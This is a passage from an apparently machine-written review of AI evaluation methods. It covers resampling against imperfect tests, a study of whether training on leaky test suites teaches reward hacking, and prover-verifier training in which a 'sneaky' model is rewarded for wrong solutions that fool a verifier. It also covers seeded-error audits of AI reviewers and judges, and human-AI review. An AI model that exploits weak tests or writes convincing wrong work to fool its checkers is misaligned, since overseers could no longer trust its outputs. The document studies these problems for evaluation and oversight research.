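Developers can select outputs without training by having a model write programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if some wrong programs pass the tests, this limits how accurate the method can be. More attempts make it more likely that a program passes, but they don't make a passing program for a given task more likely to be correct.

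Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's programming tasks are easy and half are hard. The model solves easy tasks on 90% of attempts and hard ones on 1%. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct program accepted | Tasks with a wrong program accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.7% | 51.8% |
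| 10 | 53.6% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Unlimited | 58.1% | 41.9% | 0% |

Extra attempts go mostly to the hard tasks, where a program that passes is usually wrong. If the harm from a wrong program is more than about a third of the benefit from a correct one, a single attempt is better than unlimited attempts, even if computation is free.

Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern on HumanEval, using stricter tests as the reference. When they weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Programs that passed were also more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given. A proof assistant largely avoids this limit because it almost never accepts an invalid proof.

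The wrong programs that passed were also less readable on average than the correct ones. Tests don't check how code looks, so selecting programs by test results hides errors on untested inputs without making the code look better. A human reviewer might still notice something wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also warned that models trained on imperfect tests might learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment that trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 problems. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105.

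If a weaker test suite accepts a particular wrong program, it accepts it every time, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake. Random mistakes by a checker, in contrast, tend to average out over training, and Zhang cites experiments in which up to 15% of such noise did little harm.

Training on the weaker tests did little damage. On new problems, the copy trained on them ended 0.20 percentage points behind, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. The share of reward that went to wrong programs didn't grow during training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes rather than teaching the model to look for weaknesses in the tests.

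The weaker tests did make the model seem better than it was, giving it about 8 points more reward. An audit confirmed that about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. The figures for two other small models were 45% and 63%. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the problems were short, and training lasted 400 steps. Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale, and a larger model with more training could still learn to exploit its tests.

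Zhang's result doesn't contradict the programming result of Wen and colleagues, because Zhang counted wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests, while Wen and colleagues counted those that people judged correct. A model could make the same number of errors throughout training while its code became harder to read.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Training a model for correct answers instead of approval can also make its solutions hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

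The researchers' remedy was to train the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it gets a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it gets a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
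3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, become examples for the next verifier.

This method differs from rewarding approval alone because the answer key still determines which convincing solutions earn a reward. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before training, and more of the helpful solutions were correct. But the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax".

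Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single faulty translation of words into an equation. People became less accurate at judging them, though that result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed. The method worked with a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation, but a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

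*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The experiments suggest that this can make solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, but the researchers leave detailed human tests to future work. The rewritten solution must keep the original argument. A rewriter that repaired a bad step would hide the error, as the Lean translation did when it replaced a wrong factorisation with the right one.

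## Which evaluation designs catch structural errors?

Six designs make a verdict depend more on an output's structure and less on how it looks. The first two in the table measure how good an evaluator is, and the other four give it a better way to judge.

| Design | Procedure | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors with sound controls | Plant known flaws in some sound outputs, leave others alone, and have the evaluator judge both | Evaluators that accept flawed work or reject nearly everything | Weaknesses on errors nobody planted | Writing subtle errors and confirming that the controls are sound |
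| Matched pairs | Make two versions that differ in one structural fact and show them separately | Evaluators that respond to style or subject | Evaluators that respond to traces of the editing | Control over how the output is made |
| Specific questions | Ask about each rule instead of asking for one overall rating | Faults that a general impression overlooks | Faults nobody asks about | More time per output |
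| Invariants and property-based tests | Check a relation that every correct output must satisfy | Failures on inputs nobody chose by hand | Wrong outputs that satisfy the relation | Finding relations that are strict enough |
| Recovering the structure | Turn the output back into a graph or description and compare it with the specification | Missing, extra or reversed parts | Anything the software misreads | A specification and reliable software |
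| Acting on the output | Run it or follow it and see if it works | Errors that affect the task | Errors the task tolerates | A simulator or real equipment |

### Planting errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. They made four copies of each of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, left one copy unchanged, and planted up to four types of error in each of the others: a general inconsistency, a mathematical error, a numerical error and a misused citation. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error, for example, flipped the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one made the units impossible.

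Grading errors by how hard they are to spot shows whether an evaluator misses only the subtle ones. The three strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, while two small models trained to review papers caught under 5% of even the blatant ones.

The untouched copies are used to measure false alarms, but real papers contain errors of their own, so a flag on an untouched copy may be right. Zubeldia and colleagues had judge models and software check every flag, and for most systems fewer than 10% were clearly false. J can't be calculated from this figure, because it depends on the share of sound papers that were rejected. The software that checked the mathematical flags came from Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which was one of those compared.

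In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all the errors in the first set, so he made subtler ones, often by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 of the 100 for about $0.30 per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments.

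*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a matched-pair test of chip designs, shows why false alarms matter. It used 114 pairs of short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One module in each pair met its specification and the other had a bug, usually one that a language model had made while writing code. The twelve judge models saw one module at a time and couldn't run it.

| Judge model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | J |
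|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.32 |

A test with only buggy modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 above Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of these judges were too strict, unlike the lenient judges of video and of university proofs.

Most judges did better when they saw both modules side by side, but some weaker ones changed their answer when Mahmud swapped the order. A real reviewer also has no correct version to compare with.

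A judge can also reject a flawed module for the wrong reason. Mahmud had two other models check the explanation for every bug caught, with a third to settle disagreements, and 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%.

### How a seeded test can mislead

Planting an error can leave traces, and an evaluator may detect those traces instead of the error. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 computer-generated scenes. Each scene has one correct image and ten others, each with a different physical violation. The researchers list what might give each violation away, and the table shows six of the ten.

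| Planted violation | What could give it away |
|---|---|
| Shadow in the wrong direction | The edge of a shadow copied from another image |
| Missing shadow | Smoothing where the shadow used to be |
| Missing contact shadow (the dark line where an object touches a surface) | A bright rim or halo |
| Missing reflection | A change of texture in the mirror |
| Reflection at the wrong angle | The edge of the pasted reflection |
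| Highlight in the wrong place | A broad change of colour or material |

To find out how much such traces matter, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, to name the violation in each image, then tested it on violations made in a different way. For example, they made shadows point the wrong way either by moving the light or by copying in a shadow from another image, and trained the model on only one of these methods.

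The model's average F1 score was 64.0% on new scenes made in the familiar way, 52.4% on scenes with unfamiliar objects, materials and lighting, and 40.8% on scenes with violations made by unfamiliar methods. The researchers conclude that the model had partly learned to recognize traces of how the images were made. They are probably right, but the unfamiliar images may also be harder for people. The researchers tried to match the size of the violations, but they tested people only on the familiar kind of image, where people scored 82.0%.

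*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of failures by AI agents, requires that a detector looking only for signs that an error was planted be unable to pick out the altered cases. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes a similar check by people, a blind test in which experts had to separate 12 planted defects from 12 natural ones, though so few cases could reveal only fairly obvious signs of planting.

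Another precaution is to edit the controls. A researcher who plants a wrong shadow by cutting and pasting can cut out the correct shadow in the control and paste it back in the same place. Both images will then have similar edges, but only one will have an error.

Evaluations that plant flaws must also check that the flaws are real. Mahmud started with 120 pairs but found that six "buggy" modules were logically equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the judges had seemed to miss.

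### Are planted errors easier to catch than natural ones?

Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones, but some are harder. For 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud had both a natural bug and a planted one, such as a swapped operator. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that decides whether to withhold a model's answers to questions about a database. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether models can locate the cause of a fault in a chain of data-processing steps.

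| Test | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chip code, twelve judge models pooled | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Database answers withheld | 70–100%, depending on the type of error | 43.7% |
| Data-processing faults located by GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |

The database system did even worse than the table suggests. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so its J on the model's own mistakes was only 0.08.

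The other two comparisons are less certain. The twelve judges reviewed the same 42 chip designs, so a few difficult bugs could account for most of the 28 misses on natural bugs. *DataTrace* uses only ten natural incidents, and the weakest of its three models did about equally badly on both kinds of fault.

How hard planted errors are to find depends partly on who plants them and how. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had programmers hide bugs in model-written code and check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to detect than natural bugs that earlier reviewers had caught. But the comparison makes natural bugs look easier to find than they are, because it leaves out those the earlier reviewers missed.

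A test seeded with known errors is good for comparing evaluators and finding the kinds of errors they miss. Researchers also need a reliably labeled sample of the generator's own errors to estimate how many an evaluator will miss in use.

### How many errors to plant

An evaluator that catches every planted error may still have a substantial miss rate (the same as its false acceptance rate). If it misses a share m of such errors, it will catch all n of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

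m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Errors planted | Upper bound if it misses none | Upper bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

An evaluator that catches all 60 planted errors could still miss about one in 20 errors of the same kind. Lowering this upper bound to 1% requires 299 planted errors with no misses, or 473 with one miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught all 114 bugs in Mahmud's test, so its miss rate on bugs of that kind could be as high as 2.6%.

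The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Three hundred errors in ten scenes provide less information than one error in each of 300 scenes, because an evaluator that misreads a scene may miss every error in it. Zubeldia et al. and Esfahani et al. account for this by resampling whole papers or scenes when they calculate their margins of error.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. A team that wants a 1% bound for each of six kinds needs about 1,800 errors in total, plus enough structurally sound controls to measure false rejections.

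### Asking better questions

Zubeldia and colleagues also compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with detailed instructions on what to check. On the astrophysics papers, the detailed instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 37% to 53% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 12% to 37%. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 61%. A shorter version of the 978-line instructions raised GPT-5.5 to 69%, so length isn't what matters.

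PhyGround's questions about individual physical laws work in a similar way for video. Questions may be especially useful for catching omissions like the ones in Litvak's papers, because readers rarely notice a missing sentence unless it is on a checklist.

The order in which a judge gives its verdict and reason also affects its accuracy. Mahmud's judges normally gave a verdict and then a reason. Three of the weaker judges became about 8 percentage points more accurate on average when they had to give the reason first. Telling them to trace the logic step by step after the verdict didn't help. One model labeled a module correct, then gave an explanation in which the module did the opposite of what the specification required.

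### Checking properties, structure and use

A property-based test checks a relation that must hold for every input, so software can try thousands of random inputs without knowing the right answer for each one. As an example, the table compares the median program from earlier, which returns the upper of the two middle entries when a list has even length, with another wrong program, which returns the mean.

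| Property of a median | Upper-middle program | Mean program |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the list doesn't change the result | Passes | Passes |
| Reversing the sign of every entry reverses the sign of the result | Fails | Passes |
| At least half the entries are no larger than the result, and at least half are no smaller | Passes | Fails |

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the upper-middle program returns 3. Negating every number should negate the median, so for −1, −2, −3, −4 the program should return −3, but it returns −2. The tester can catch this error without knowing that the true median of the first list is 2.5. But each of the last two properties catches only one of the wrong programs, so someone still has to judge which properties to test.

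The ruler tests for perspective and the 1:3:5 ratio for falling objects are invariants of the same kind. Mathematics has others, such as the rule that both sides of an equation must have the same units. Software can check these, but an AI reviewer won't necessarily use that software. The coding agent Claude Code wrote no scripts to check the astrophysics papers when given the one-sentence request, but it wrote 21 when given the detailed instructions. It then caught 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools.

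Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never fetched the cited papers, although it could have. It caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47%. Skepthical had no advantage on the machine-learning papers, where the models seem to know the literature better.

Recovering an output's structure is most useful when there is a specification to compare it with, as when SciFlow-Bench turns diagrams back into graphs. If only the author knows what the output should mean, the author can confirm the recovered parts one by one, as with the hypotheses of a Lean theorem. Evaluators can also test an output by acting on it, which requires no such comparison. For example, *Dream.exe* has a simulated robot copy a video.

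### Do AI critics help people find errors?

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, to list problems in model-written code. It caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes per review. It also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. When contractors edited its list, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nonexistent bugs.

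The results were less encouraging in another experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). Participants who started from a ChatGPT review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who started without one. ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the problems on average. Participants kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, so they added little of their own.

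Newer AI reviewers can match good human reviewers in some respects. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged in turn whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, rather than giving a single overall score.

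| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. The comparison may favor the AI reviewers, because only they were limited to five criticisms per paper and required to quote evidence. The study also has no list of known errors in the papers, so it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

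About 26% of the AI criticisms raised a point that no human reviewer had made, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. A second AI reviewer adds less, because criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairings, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

The amount of reasoning an assistant shows can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by a language model. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

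Showing raters the AI system's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made them too ready to follow it when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new material.

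Debate between AI systems is another form of assistance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading arguments from a single AI adviser, which might be defending either answer, didn't help.

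But the percentages correspond to 92 judges, so the 95% interval for accuracy after the debate is about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debates may have done little more than make people doubt their mistaken first impressions. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial in which an assistant helped people check the documents in court cases where the defendant hadn't responded. Accuracy rose by 6.0% and review time fell by over 25%. Planted errors can separately test whether people notice an assistant's mistakes. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers altered an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

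### A protocol for robot-training videos

Suppose a team wants to train a robot arm on 10,000 generated clips of household tasks, and will accept physical errors in at most 5% of the clips it uses. It could use the following procedure, which nobody seems to have tested as a whole.

1. The team lists the errors that matter to the robot, such as objects that vanish, move without contact, pass through each other or fall at the wrong rate. It ignores odd background textures.
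2. It simulates 300 scenes and renders each one twice, once correctly and once with a planted error. It also takes 200 clips from the generator itself. Two experts label these in slow motion, and a third settles disagreements.
3. Tracking software measures how the objects move. A judge model watches each clip separately, answers a question about each kind of error and gives its reasons before its verdict.
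4. If the software and the judge model disagree, a trained rater decides. The rater sees the measured paths but neither verdict.
5. The team mixes the test clips into the ordinary work, so that raters don't know which ones they are. It reports false acceptances for each kind of error, false rejections, J and the upper bounds, with separate figures for planted and natural errors.
6. An expert reviews any clip that the software can't track or the rater is unsure about, and any task that the test clips didn't cover. Experts also check 300 random accepted clips from every batch. If the generator or the judge model changes, the team repeats the test.

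In an invented example, the process accepts 90% of sound clips, 10% of clips with planted errors and 40% of the generator's own flawed clips. It accepts 7,000 of 10,000 new clips. The share of new clips that are sound is (0.70 − f)/(0.90 − f), where f is the false acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of correction to allow for a judge model's mistakes when they counted overlapping criticisms.

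| False acceptance rate used | J | Estimated sound clips in 10,000 | Estimated flawed clips among the 7,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, 10% | 0.80 | 7,500 | 250 (4%) |
| Natural errors, 40% | 0.50 | 6,000 | 1,600 (23%) |

A team that had tested only planted errors would think the batch met its 5% limit. To guard against this, experts check 300 accepted clips, and the team releases the batch only if the experts find at most eight flawed ones, because if 5% of the accepted clips were flawed, a sample would contain eight or fewer only about 3% of the time. If 23% were flawed, the experts should find about 69.

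The team would then hold the batch and look at the errors by type. If most involve liquids, it can drop the clips that show liquids or send only those to experts. Having an expert watch all 7,000 clips for two minutes each would take about 233 hours.

Before using a batch that passes screening, the team can train one copy of the robot's control program on accepted clips and another on the same number of unscreened clips, then compare how often each completes real tasks. If the first copy does no better, the screening may be removing errors that don't affect the robot's performance or missing ones that do.
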